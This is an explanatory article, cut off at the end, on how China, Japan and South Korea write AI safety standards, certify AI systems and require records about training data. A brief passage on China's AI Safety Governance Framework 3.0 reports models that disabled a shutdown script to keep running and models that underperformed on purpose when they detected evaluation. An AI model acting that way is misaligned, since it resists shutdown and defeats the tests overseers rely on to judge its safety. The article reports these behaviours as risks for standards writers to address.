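# AI safety standards, data transparency and certification in East Asia

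## What East Asia was said to lack in 2017

AI safety standards, data transparency and certification let outsiders judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A standard sets out in writing the requirements a product or organisation must meet and how to check them. Data transparency means people can learn what data a system collects, what data its developer trained it on, where that data came from and who receives it. Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Regulation can make any of these compulsory, but without a law, a standard binds only those who accept it in a contract. East Asia here means mainland China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Most of the region's AI-specific standards, certificates and laws date from after 2017, and the five places share no system for them.

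### The complaint

On 24 November 2017, the higher education news site University World News published Yojana Sharma's *Robots bring Asia into the AI research ethics debate*. The article quoted Pascale Fung, a professor of electronic and computer engineering at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), on what the region lacked. Fung's main concern was standards for the ethical adoption of AI. She left open whether East Asia also needed regulation, and of what kind, adding that the region had not yet had that conversation. She also said there was "no transparency about dataflow" and "no certification of AI safety".

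Fung did not define these terms in the interview. "Dataflow" could mean the data that goes into a model during training, or the data that leaves a user's phone. Sharma's emphasis was closer to the second meaning. She described Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as companies that gather and use huge amounts of consumer data with few legal limits. The two meanings call for different rules, since a user cannot learn from a list of training data which company now holds her messages.

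Fung also saw it as her role to promote East Asian participation in the Partnership on AI, a consortium that Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had set up the year before to work out ethical standards. HKUST had just become its first Asian university member. A few months later, in a column for HKUST's *In Focus* (2018), she called the fear of machines overtaking humanity unfounded and pointed instead to near-term problems of safety, transparency and security.

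Fung told Sharma that if nobody worked on guidelines now, there would be "a huge accident", and regulation would then come a bit too late. She gave no example of such an accident, but she had healthcare in mind, where she said there were "absolutely no guidelines" for the use of AI. The week before, news had come that a robot from the Chinese company iFlytek had passed the written test of China's national medical licensing examination. iFlytek said it meant the robot to assist doctors, of whom China had far too few, especially in the countryside. Fung's position was that AI may advise, but doctors, who are certified to practise, should make the life-and-death decisions.

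The iFlytek case illustrates the gap. A licensing examination is a kind of standard, but one designed for people. A pass shows that a machine can answer the questions, but not how well it handles a patient who describes the symptoms badly, or what happens to the patient's words afterwards.

Fung also worried about who writes the rules. She said that East Asian countries, including China, had taken very little part in international standards associations. Much of the work on AI ethics was then taking place at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineers' association that also publishes standards. More than 150 experts had contributed to the first version of its guidance on ethical AI, but critics saw the result as largely Western. The IEEE was preparing a new version with comments from Asia. Fung thought that Asians would not accept rules made without them. She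 had no doubt that China was interested, and said the Chinese would not want to be left out.

Sara Mattingly Jordan of Virginia Tech, who was collating the comments for the IEEE, asked how a vendor could operate if every nation or university published its own code of ethical data standards. A company selling one product in five places would have to satisfy five codes that might contradict each other. This concern is in some tension with Fung's request, in her HKUST column, for ethical principles that take account of the culture and philosophy of Asian societies, because a regional code would give vendors another set of rules to satisfy. Both aims could be met only if East Asians helped to write a common code.

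The claim that the conversation had not happened was too sweeping as a description of the region. In South Korea, an institute for the robot industry had published a robot ethics charter in 2007. China's State Council had issued its plan for a new generation of AI in July 2017, four months before the interview. The measures in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) include a framework of AI standards, an open system of supervision and a test platform to promote "AI security certification". (The Chinese word anquan, 安全, means both safety and security.) In Japan, officials and company executives had argued about certification in some detail the previous winter. But these were plans and drafts, and none of them would have enabled a hospital to buy a certified chatbot in November 2017, so the complaint holds on that point.

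### How the tools depend on one another

Suppose a hospital wants to put a chatbot on its website. Patients type in their symptoms, and the chatbot tells them to go to the emergency department, book an appointment or stay at home. The hospital's director asks whether the chatbot is safe.

Nobody can judge whether the chatbot is safe until someone has written down what "safe" means for this product. To use invented figures, a standard might require that doctors write 1,000 descriptions of heart attacks in words patients use, and that the chatbot send at least 990 of these patients to the emergency department. The exact number matters less than ensuring that two examiners who follow the same text reach the same verdict. If the standard required only that the chatbot be "reliable", each examiner would have to decide what that meant.

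If the chatbot scores 995 but the developer trained it on those same 1,000 descriptions, the score reflects memory and the hospital has learned almost nothing. Only a record of the training data would reveal the overlap. That record might also show that every case came from adults, which would make the score a poor guide to how the chatbot will treat children. The director also needs to know which company stores the symptoms that patients type in, in which country, and whether the developer will use them to train its next model. A tester cannot learn any of this from the chatbot's answers alone.

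The hospital could in principle run the tests and read the records itself, but most hospitals have no one on staff who could do this, and each would have to pay for the same work. An independent body can do the work once for all of them and publish the result as a certificate. The certificate's value depends on the standard behind it. An "AI" certificate may show only that the developer manages its paperwork well, which is no evidence of how well its system handles heart attacks. The value also depends on the certifying body, so many countries have an accreditation system, in which an authority confirms that the body is competent.

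None of this is binding, so the developer may decline to be tested and the hospital may buy the chatbot anyway. A law could forbid hospitals to use uncertified chatbots. A milder law could require developers to keep records for an inspector, or make the hospital pay for harm if it had skipped the check. Even without a law, the hospital can achieve some of this by writing the standard into its purchase contract.

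In December 2016, eleven months before Fung spoke, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) sketched a very similar scheme in discussion points for a set of "AI Development Guidelines". Developers would volunteer information about their systems in a form that others could trust. A third party would assess it against the guidelines' principles and certify the system. If a certified system then injured someone, the law would protect the user who had relied on the certificate, for instance by treating that user as not negligent. The ministry also suggested attaching conditions to public purchasing and research grants. The design is clever because certification is voluntary, yet a hospital would have a strong reason to prefer a certified product. The scheme would still have needed legislation, because only a statute or a court can reduce someone's liability, and it depended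 on what developers chose to reveal.

### The case for waiting

The same officials thought it premature even to consider new legal regulation because AI was in its infancy. They wrote that governments should share information and refrain from regulating at least until the likelihood of harm became conspicuous. They sought public comment on the points from 28 December 2016 to 31 January 2017. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business association, thought even the voluntary scheme went too far, replying that disclosure by developers and third-party certification might discourage developers and impede innovation. It preferred to address privacy when people use a system rather than during development.

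The minutes of the ministry's expert subcommittee on development principles (開発原則分科会) for 16 February 2017 record both sides of the argument. Kazushi Kuse of IBM Japan found the draft looser than before but still too strict. Yoshitaka Sugihara of Google Japan wanted companies to share good practice rather than have conditions imposed on them. Shuya Hayashi, a law professor at Nagoya University, said that because patents often come with standards, a standard written early can give the patent holder lasting power over a market. On the other side, the engineer Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo warned that if Japan alone had no governance, its companies might be unable to do business in America or Europe. The chairman, Susumu Hirano, argued that many people were anxious about AI and that neither development nor adoption would advance until that anxiety eased. Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Chuo University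 observed that even non-binding guidelines need some incentive if anyone is to follow them.

There was also a technical reason for caution. The British roboticist Alan Winfield (2017), in *Part 1: Autonomous Systems and Safety*, pointed out that the usual methods of safety assurance assume that a certified system will never change. This suits an aircraft autopilot, which does not learn, but a system that learns changes its behaviour, so its certificate no longer describes it accurately. A requirement copied from older medical devices could therefore be the wrong one for the hospital chatbot. A developer can avoid this problem by freezing the model and having each version certified separately, but then every update needs a new test, and a small company may stop updating.

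In Sharma's article, Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director of the IEEE's standards association, argued for doing without law. He described the association's standards as "recommendations from peer to peer" and said customers may choose a product, even at a higher price, if its producer can show that it is trustworthy and respects privacy. That may be true of customers who can tell which products meet that description, but a patient who opens a hospital's website does not choose the chatbot, and the hospital that does choose it needs the evidence Fung said was missing. Mattingly Jordan was doubtful about leaving the matter to the profession. She said the industry was relying on the judgment and ethics of individuals, which she called "pretty fragile".

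Fung and the Japanese ministry differed on what would prompt action. The ministry wanted to see that harm had become likely before it considered a law, while Fung expected the prompt to be an accident. Waiting does little harm if small failures accumulate where people can see them, and the eventual rules will be better for it. But if the failures stay hidden because nobody keeps records, the ministry's condition might never be met until something dreadful happened. This is a fairly strong reason to ask for records before anything else, since a government would need them to see that harm had become likely. It is a weaker reason for compulsory certificates, which need a settled standard.

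JANE's position has not changed much. In a December 2025 opinion (新経済連盟) on a Japanese government draft guideline, it agreed that the guideline should set no absolute level and that each organisation should make its own efforts. It complained that the government had given industry only about a week to comment.

### Principles first

Officials first answered concerns like Fung's with lists of ethical principles. Japan had produced a prototype in July 2017. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017) set out nine principles, including transparency, controllability, safety and privacy. The conference, a group of experts convened by the communications ministry, offered them as "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law". The draft does not include the certification scheme of the previous December. In April 2018 South Korea's National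 Information Society Agency published guidelines based on publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. Japan's government adopted social principles for "human-centric" AI in 2019, and that June a national expert committee in China issued eight principles, from "harmony and friendship" to "agile governance".

In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, Danit Gal (2019) compared how far people in the three countries treat AI and robots as tools or as partners. She placed South Korea at the tool end, China in the middle and Japan towards the partner end. These differences came mostly from popular culture, local practice and academic thought, but official policy in all three countries leaned towards treating AI and robots as tools.

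The lists were close to useless for checking anything. Under the Japanese principle of transparency, developers "should pay attention to" whether others can verify a system's inputs and outputs and whether its judgments can be explained. In a footnote, the Conference toward AI Network Society added that it was not asking developers to disclose algorithms, source code or learning data. Its reasons, privacy and trade secrets, were sensible. But an examiner who is not allowed to ask what data the hospital chatbot learned from cannot tell whether that data included the test.

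*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares the Chinese AI principles with the European Union's ethics guidelines. The European text requires AI to be fair, while the Chinese text calls on developers to eliminate prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible". Similarly, the European text requires transparency, while the Chinese text calls for continuous improvement in it. No developer can fail such a test, since any effort might be as much as was possible. Both texts also promote privacy, but the European guidelines protect people from companies and the state, while the Chinese ones, as Fung and Etienne read them, are aimed at companies and malicious actors and leave the state with full access. A chatbot that passed hospital records to a government ministry might therefore violate privacy in the European sense but not in the Chinese one.

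It would be unfair to blame the principles for not regulating AI, since they were not written to do so. "These principles are not paths to regulation," Fung and Etienne wrote of the Chinese list. They saw it as guidance towards a common good, for a public that largely trusts its government, and noted that China had already made strict laws where it saw an immediate problem, as with personal data. The Japanese draft was meant to start a discussion among governments. Hori complained in the February meeting that commenters had mistaken it for binding domestic law.

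By 2021, one of Fung's original complaints was partly out of date. She and Etienne reported that Chinese representatives were now active in the IEEE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and China had begun to act on standards. The Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System* (2020), issued jointly with the internet regulator and several ministries, called for specific standards across basic and applied AI, with the most detail on language and speech. Certification had progressed less, and Fung and Etienne's article leaves open whether auditing bodies should certify all AI products.

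## How AI safety standards are written and what force they have

Two Chinese committees carry out most of the work that the 2020 guidelines called for. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes most of the country's AI safety standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. SC42 covers AI more broadly, from chips to datasets. Their documents differ in force. Mandatory national standards (GB) bind everyone who sells the products they cover, while recommended standards (GB/T) are formally voluntary. Guidance documents (GB/Z) cover matters that are still too new for a full standard. TC260's secretariat also issues practice guides, which it can publish by itself.

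### From work plan to published text

TC260 made the safety of AI agents one of six priorities in its work plan for 2026, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. An agent is a system that carries out tasks with other software instead of only answering questions. The committee followed the plan with a 90-page report that maps 11 threats, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years.

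The drafting then moved to TC260's new working group on AI safety. The group met in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 and discussed progress on a mandatory standard for agents, according to 新浪网's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), a post by a small news account on the Sina portal. Members also voted on whether six guidance documents were ready for public comment. The documents cover AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government.

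The agent standard has not passed this stage, so an older text better illustrates the later ones. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, has tracked TC260's basic security requirements for generative AI services. A preliminary draft came out in October 2023, and TC260 issued the requirements as a technical document in February 2024, after adding a clause on the hardware and software underneath the model. In May 2024 it released a draft national standard for comment. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, dates from April 2025 and became public two months later. It is now the main standard the CAC uses when it has chatbots tested before release.

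About twenty months passed between the first draft and the public text, which is a long time in this field. The technical document helped by giving companies something to work from while the formal standard went through its stages.

Practice guides are produced faster, but they leave less time for comment. TC260 released a draft guide on AI in healthcare in June 2026, and LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), dated 11 June, gave 24 June as the deadline for comments. A hospital that learned of the draft from that notice had 13 days to respond. Under the draft, physicians remain the decision-makers in medical practice, which is close to what Fung asked for in 2017.

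### Who does the drafting

The companies that will have to follow the standards help write them. TC260's draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), the general part of a practice guide on the safe use of AI, lists 22 drafting organisations "and others". Most are state bodies, including the CAC's own data and technology centre and the statistics centre of the National Health Commission. Two are state-owned banks, and six are technology companies: Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Huawei, Kuaishou, Xiaomi and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance. None of the 22 is a patients' or consumers' organisation.

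There is a good case for including the companies in the working group. Engineers who run a chatbot know which tests are feasible and which ones a developer could pass by a trick, and few officials do. But those engineers also know which requirements would cost their employers most, and they have good reason to argue against them. Some members of the group have other interests, such as Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and reports that it has joined.

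Foreign companies play a smaller part. In December 2025 SC42's working group on models published three recommended standards on large models, covering general requirements, test methods and service maturity. Siemens was the only foreign company to work on the first two, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European standards expert posted to China. Hayashi warned in Tokyo in 2017 that an early standard can give some companies lasting power over a market. This may apply here too, although there is no evidence that it has happened.

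Chinese experts also help write international standards. The main forum for AI is a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose standards carry the prefix ISO/IEC. SESEC reports that more than 100 Chinese experts from SC42 take part in it. They have led work on six published international standards and are leading work on five more.

However, China adapts the standards its experts help write abroad. Drafters from Alibaba Cloud are contributing to an international specification on the risks of generative AI, and they have used its structure for a Chinese standard on the same subject. One of them said at the December meeting that the technical content was unlikely to suit China directly and would need substantial changes. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national version first, partly for the advantage of moving early. A vendor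 that sells in China and Europe may therefore face two standards with the same chapters but different tests, which is roughly what Mattingly Jordan feared.

### What makes a standard binding

China's Standardization Law forbids companies to make, sell, import or provide products and services that fail a mandatory standard, but only encourages them to use recommended standards. Very few AI standards are mandatory so far.

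GB 45438-2025 sets out how providers should label AI-generated content. It took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a CAC regulation that makes labelling mandatory. The standard calls for two labels. The first is visible or audible, such as a line of text beside a chatbot's answer, a mark on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. A recording may instead play "AI" in Morse code. The second label is hidden in the file's metadata. It identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the provider and a reference number.

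The labelling rules are precise enough for two examiners to agree on whether a picture complies. The characters in the label must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, so a picture of 1,000 by 2,000 pixels needs characters at least 50 pixels high. But the labels may not work, because a user can crop out the visible mark, and a screenshot doesn't keep the metadata. Meeting the standard also doesn't show that the content is true or harmless.

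In August 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a mandatory standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where the vehicle drives itself but a person must take over when asked, and at Level 4, where the vehicle needs no such help within its operating conditions. The standard does not cover automated parking. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) lists the main duties. Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on closed sites and on roads. A Level 3 vehicle must be able to monitor whether its driver is ready to take over. Manufacturers must also run safety processes throughout the product's life, which partly addresses Winfield's point that a certificate no longer fits a system that keeps changing.

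Both standards deal with things an inspector can check: whether a label is present, and whether a car detects that its driver has fallen asleep. The planned standard for agents will be harder to write, because an agent can go wrong in any program it has access to.

A recommended standard can also gain force indirectly. According to SESEC, SC42 wrote its three standards on large models to support existing regulations on synthetic content and generative AI. If a regulation requires a service to be reliable, for example, the regulator's testers may use the recommended standard to decide what "reliable" means. A company can then ignore the standard without breaking the law, but it has to persuade the testers that its own method is as good, so most companies will find it cheaper to follow the standard.

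A document can also become more binding over time. SC42 is preparing nine guidance documents on agents, on topics such as how one agent identifies itself to another. Experts at the December meeting said that after a pilot phase these might become recommended standards or, where warranted, mandatory ones. Companies therefore have reason to treat a Chinese guidance document as a possible early version of a mandatory rule.

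### Grading an application

On 15 July 2026 TC260 released a draft recommended standard on classifying and grading AI applications by risk. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), the developer or operator first classifies the application by the setting in which people use it, the task it performs, and how capable and autonomous it is. They then combine the probability of each risk with the severity of its consequences. The five levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. The highest result sets the level for the whole application.

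The hospital chatbot from the previous section is an example. Its setting is healthcare, and its task is decision support, since it tells patients whether to go to the emergency department. Its autonomy is modest because it only gives advice. An appendix to the draft lists risks in five domains, and the table takes one risk from each. The risks and ratings are invented.

| Domain | What could go wrong | Probability | Severity | Level |
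|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker takes the chatbot offline for a day | Possible | Slight | Low |
| Information | Patients' symptoms leak | Unlikely | Serious | Relatively serious |
| Physical world | A patient with a heart attack is told to stay at home | About once a year | A death | Major |
| Cognition | Patients trust the chatbot more than their doctor | Likely | Slight | General |
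| Ethics | Advice is worse for speakers of a dialect | Possible | Moderate | General |

The third row is based on the chatbot's test, in which it missed 5 of 1,000 heart attacks. If 200 people with heart attacks consult it in a year, the hospital should expect one miss a year (200 × 0.005 = 1). That rates as major, so the chatbot as a whole is rated major too. Averaging the five results would have given a less severe rating, because with the levels numbered from one to five, the average is 2.4, which is closest to "general".

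The hospital can use the rule to decide where to spend its money. Having a nurse check every "stay at home" answer might lower the grade, but better protection against hackers would not change it. If the hospital let the chatbot cancel appointments by itself, it would have to repeat the whole exercise, because the application would have become more autonomous.

The draft is written for developers and operators, so its weak point is that they may be grading their own systems. The estimate of one miss a year depends on a test that the developer may have designed, and an easier test would produce a lower grade. Li Yangchun, an official at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a possible remedy in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published by 央广网, the website of China's state radio. Companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results, and regulators would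 make spot checks.

China Briefing gives the deadline for public comment as 13 September 2027 and calls the 14-month window unusually long. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* gives the same date. The year is probably a mistake, perhaps one in the original notice. TC260 allowed 60 days for comment on another batch of drafts, from 26 August to 25 October, according to USITO (2026), an office that represents American technology companies in China. Sixty days from 15 July is 13 September 2026. If that was the deadline, comments have closed and a final version could come much sooner than the first two reports suggest.

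### The framework behind the standards

The idea of grading comes from the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks, each paired with technical and organisational countermeasures. TC260 has issued three versions, each during the annual cybersecurity week in September. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a toolbox.

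Version 1.0 (2024) dealt with flaws inside AI systems, such as unreliable models and poor data, and with the harm people can do by using them. Version 2.0 (2025) went further into effects on society. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that version 2.0 discussed more fully both lost jobs and open models, whose defects can spread to every product built on them. Version 2.0 also warned that extremists might obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people might lose control of advanced systems. For extreme situations, it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control". It also introduced grading by level of intelligence, kind of application and scale of use.

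TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds sections on agents, on robots and other machines with AI in them, and on AI that carries out cyberattacks. One passage describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep running, and models that deliberately performed worse when they detected that they were being evaluated. The second behavior is a problem for standards writers, because the heart attack test is useful only if the chatbot behaves the same way with patients as it does with examiners.

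Scale of use is still a grading factor in version 3.0, but it is not one of the three dimensions in the July draft. Under the draft, a chatbot used in one hospital would fall into the same class as the same chatbot used in a thousand, and the difference in scale could affect only the estimates of probability and severity. TC260 may still make the two texts consistent.

The framework carries no penalties, so its influence has to come through later documents, and that influence has been considerable. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer note that standards on labelling were in effect within nine months of that list. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading, and the draft followed in July 2026. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into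 binding rules much faster than the United States would. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law writes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products.

In a state television report on version 3.0, republished by 央广网, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that regular professional testing was still missing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. The framework describes these risks, but companies still have no agreed way to show that they have dealt with them.

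### Safety and security in one word

The titles of both the framework and the list of standards that followed it contain the Chinese word *anquan*, which can correctly be translated as either "safety" or "security". English readers may not notice the shared word because translations differ. SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025) uses "security", while SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) uses "safety". Sheehan and Singer call the list a draft "AI Safety Standards System".

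The choice matters because anquan covers more than either English word suggests. In version 3.0, a single chapter on risks deals with a model that invents facts, a robot that injures someone, a model that produces illegal information and a foreign government that cuts off the supply of chips. CSET found that the draft standard for generative AI services was mainly about preventing output the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography, bullying and defamation to criticism of the party's monopoly on power. A developer could therefore work hard to meet a Chinese "AI safety" standard without making its chatbot better at recognising a heart attack, and a medically excellent chatbot could fail because of an answer about history.

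The standards still have some value for safety in the narrower sense, because they also cover leaked personal data and biased algorithms, which worry regulators everywhere. But readers have to check the individual clauses to see which kind of risk they address, because the title doesn't show this.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea rely more on international texts. Japan's standard for AI terms, JIS X 22989, is a translation of an ISO/IEC standard, and South Korea's standards agency issues Korean editions of ISO/IEC texts. Both countries have also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. In both, national standards are voluntary unless a law cites them.

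Where the international texts are too general, national institutes add technical guidance. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology published a guideline on machine learning quality in 2020. It helps developers set a target for how safe or accurate a system must be and check the data and model against it. In South Korea, the science ministry and the Telecommunications Technology Association, an industry standards body, have published guidebooks with requirements that developers can check for themselves. Neither country has an equivalent of TC260's framework, which has a regulator's backing and includes a list of planned standards.

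The international route suits exporters, because a German customer will already know the ISO/IEC standard that a Japanese company follows. It also limits any one government's influence over a standard, since experts from many countries have to agree. But the need for agreement makes the standards more general. An international committee can agree that an organisation should assess its risks, but it will rarely agree on how many heart attacks a chatbot may fail to detect. China's route reaches particular products and sectors more quickly, and it gives the state more say over what counts as a risk.

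### Counting standards and reading them

In August 2026 Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, told a press conference that China had formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) gives no breakdown of the figure. A 2024 government guide had set a target of at least 50 new national and sector standards by 2026.

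The number of standards is a poor measure of safety. According to SESEC, the Chinese system included 344 AI standards, finished or planned, by December 2025, of which 136 were national and 208 were for particular sectors. One series grades the intelligence of consumer devices and has nine parts, including one each for glasses, loudspeakers and earphones. These may be useful to shoppers, but they add as much to the total as nine standards for hospitals would. The total also doesn't show how many standards are mandatory or how many companies comply. CSET thought it unclear how closely Chinese developers, in their rush to build new models, would follow the standards on generative AI. A better measure would be the number of products tested against a safety standard and the share that failed.

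Complying with a standard also requires access to its text. CSET found that TC260 had recently become less open, often withholding the full text of new generative AI standards for months. The basic requirements appeared two months late. The committee also finished two other standards in April 2025, one on training data and one on the people who label it. Both were due to take effect on 1 November, but as of 19 December CSET had still not found a public copy of either.

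TC260 does not seem to have explained the delays, which may simply be due to slow editing. Earlier drafts of both standards had been public since April 2024, but they are a poor substitute for the final text because changing a single number can determine whether a product passes. Companies on the drafting list know what the final text contains, while start-ups, foreign vendors and hospitals checking their suppliers have to wait.

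## What developers must record about training data

GB/T 45652-2025, the Chinese standard on training data, builds on section 4 of GB/T 45654-2025, the main standard for generative AI services. Together they specify in some detail what a developer should record about a model's training data. GB/T 45652-2025 was one of the texts that CSET could not find in December 2025, but the news service MLex hosts a full copy.

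Who can read these records is a separate question. A developer's engineers need them to find and remove bad material, and a regulator or outside tester needs them to check that the developer followed the rules. Members of the public, such as a hospital that buys a chatbot, the patients who use it and the authors whose work was used to train it, need some account of the data to decide whether to trust the product or sue its maker. A rule can give one of these groups access and leave the others uninformed. For example, if the chatbot was trained on the same questions used to test it on heart attacks, the evidence may be in the developer's files, which the hospital's director cannot see.

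### What Chinese developers must check and keep

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, requires developers to check every data source twice. A source can be a website's domain, a company that supplies data or an open dataset. Before collecting anything, the developer examines a random sample and must not collect from the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting, the developer samples the data again and must not train on any of it if that share exceeds 5%.

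The phrase covers 29 kinds of risk in four groups, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, pornography, discrimination, and breaches of copyright and privacy. Mere inaccuracy falls in a fifth group, which the source check does not cover. A health forum full of wrong advice about chest pain would therefore pass the check, unless the reviewers classed the advice as "false and harmful information", which is one of the 29 risks.

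The developer must also be able to show how it obtained the data. Appendix B of the standard describes how an examiner can check this, and every item in the examiner's sample has to pass.

| Kind of data | What the developer must have | What the examiner samples |
|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | A licence whose terms it follows, or written permission | At least 10% of the datasets |
| Data it collected itself | Records of when and where it collected them, and nothing that the owner had barred from collection | At least 1,000 items for the records, and 100 of them for barred material |
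| Bought data | A contract, the seller's commitments on source, quality and safety with evidence, and a record that it reviewed them | At least 10% of the transactions |
| Users' inputs | A record that the users authorised this use | At least 10% of the inputs, or 1,000 |

A website can bar collection through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers (programs that gather web pages automatically) should not collect. The developer must appoint someone responsible for copyright, set rules for managing copyright risk and open a channel for copyright complaints.

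Developers need a person's consent or another legal ground to use their personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information such as medical details. The examiner samples at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and a single item without a legal ground is enough to fail. This is much stricter than the 5% rule. If one item in 1,000 lacked a legal ground, a sample of 4,000 would include no such items less than 2% of the time (0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). Hardly any model trained on web pages could pass if consent were the only ground, so in practice passing must depend heavily on a clause in China's personal information law that allows reasonable use of information people have already made public.

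The standard is only recommended, but it adds detail to a binding duty. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which discusses an earlier draft of the standard, links the rules on data sources to Article 7 of China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI.

GB/T 45652-2025 goes further and requires developers to attach a record to each piece of training data. Data from the web must carry the address of its page. Data from another organisation must carry the names of the dataset and the organisation, and data from a user must carry the name of the service and an identifier for the user. Developers must also separate and label training batches so that someone can later trace which data went into each training round.

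These labels also create a privacy risk. If a patient's question to the hospital chatbot becomes training data, the label ties it to the patient's account. The standard recommends removing identifying details and storing the key separately, but examiners treat both steps as optional.

Each type of data, such as images or text in one language, must come from at least two sources, and each source must supply at least 1%. Developers who use foreign data must include a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data in the same batch. CSET's translator notes that the Chinese word for "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A developer therefore could not train a chatbot for a Hong Kong hospital only on Hong Kong medical texts without breaking this rule.

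Developers have further duties during fine-tuning, the later stage in which they train a general model for a particular field. If another AI system wrote some of the data, the developer must record that system's provider and version, and when the developer obtained the data. Many developers now train new models on the output of older ones, and the new models can pick up the older models' mistakes.

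### A limit of 5% applied to a sample

A developer that wants to use a patients' forum might have reviewers read a random sample of posts. GB/T 45654-2025 sets no size for this sample, but it requires at least 4,000 items of each type of data for a later manual check of data the developer has already filtered. This example uses the same number. If the reviewers find 220 bad posts among the 4,000, the rate is 5.5%, and the developer cannot use the forum.

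A different sample of 4,000 posts would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures how much such figures vary by chance, is √(0.055 × 0.945 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0036, or 0.36 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 4.8% to 6.2%. The forum's true share of bad posts could well be 4.9%, in which case the developer has rejected a source that met the limit.

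A sample can also pass a forum that should fail. If 5.5% of all posts on a forum are bad, it would still pass about 9% of the time, because the sample would contain 200 bad posts or fewer. With 4,000 posts, such errors mostly affect sources close to the limit, and a regulator could accept them. If a developer reads only 100 posts, however, a forum with 8% bad posts would pass 18% of the time. A developer that drew three such samples and kept the best would get the forum through 45% of the time, and an examiner who saw only the record of the best sample would find nothing wrong with it.

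A minimum sample size would remove most of this problem. TC260 could also require the upper end of the interval to be below 5%, which would allow at most 174 bad posts in a sample of 4,000. Developers would then have a reason to read more posts, since a larger sample narrows the interval.

Neither change would help with disagreement among the reviewers. The forum failed by 20 posts. Two teams of reviewers who differed on only one post in 100 would differ on 40 posts, enough to reverse the result. They would differ on questions such as whether a post about a herbal cure is "false and harmful".

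After filtering, at least 96% of a manually checked sample must be free of the listed risks. A dataset of a billion items could meet that standard even if 40 million of them contained those risks.

### Who sees the Chinese records

Developers share almost all of this information only with their examiners. The section of GB/T 45654-2025 on transparency towards users requires a chatbot's website to state whom the service suits and what its limits are, summarise the models and algorithms behind it, and list the personal information it collects and why. It does not require the website to state where the training data came from.

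The service must show users prominently whether it trains on what they type and let them switch this off, for instance within four clicks of the main screen. This disclosure covers part of what Fung may have meant by "dataflow" in 2017, but users do not learn from it which other companies receive the data.

GB/T 45652-2025 requires developers to publish information in only one case. A developer that fine-tunes a model over several rounds must "record and make public" when it changed the data and what it changed. But in the standard's matching test, the examiner checks only that the developer recorded these things. A developer can therefore pass without publishing anything, and few will probably do more than the test requires.

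### Japan's code asks for publication

On 25 August 2026, Japan's government adopted a Principle Code on generative AI and intellectual property, which calls on companies to publish an outline of their training data and methods. The code is not legally binding (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*, 2026). Disclosure matters to authors because they may want to know whether their work was used, even when they cannot refuse. Japanese copyright law generally lets developers train on published works without permission, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright holder.

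The method is "comply or explain", borrowed from Japan's code for institutional investors. A company that accepts the code either follows each principle or publishes its reasons for not doing so. The draft of 18 August 2026, a week before adoption, sets out three principles:

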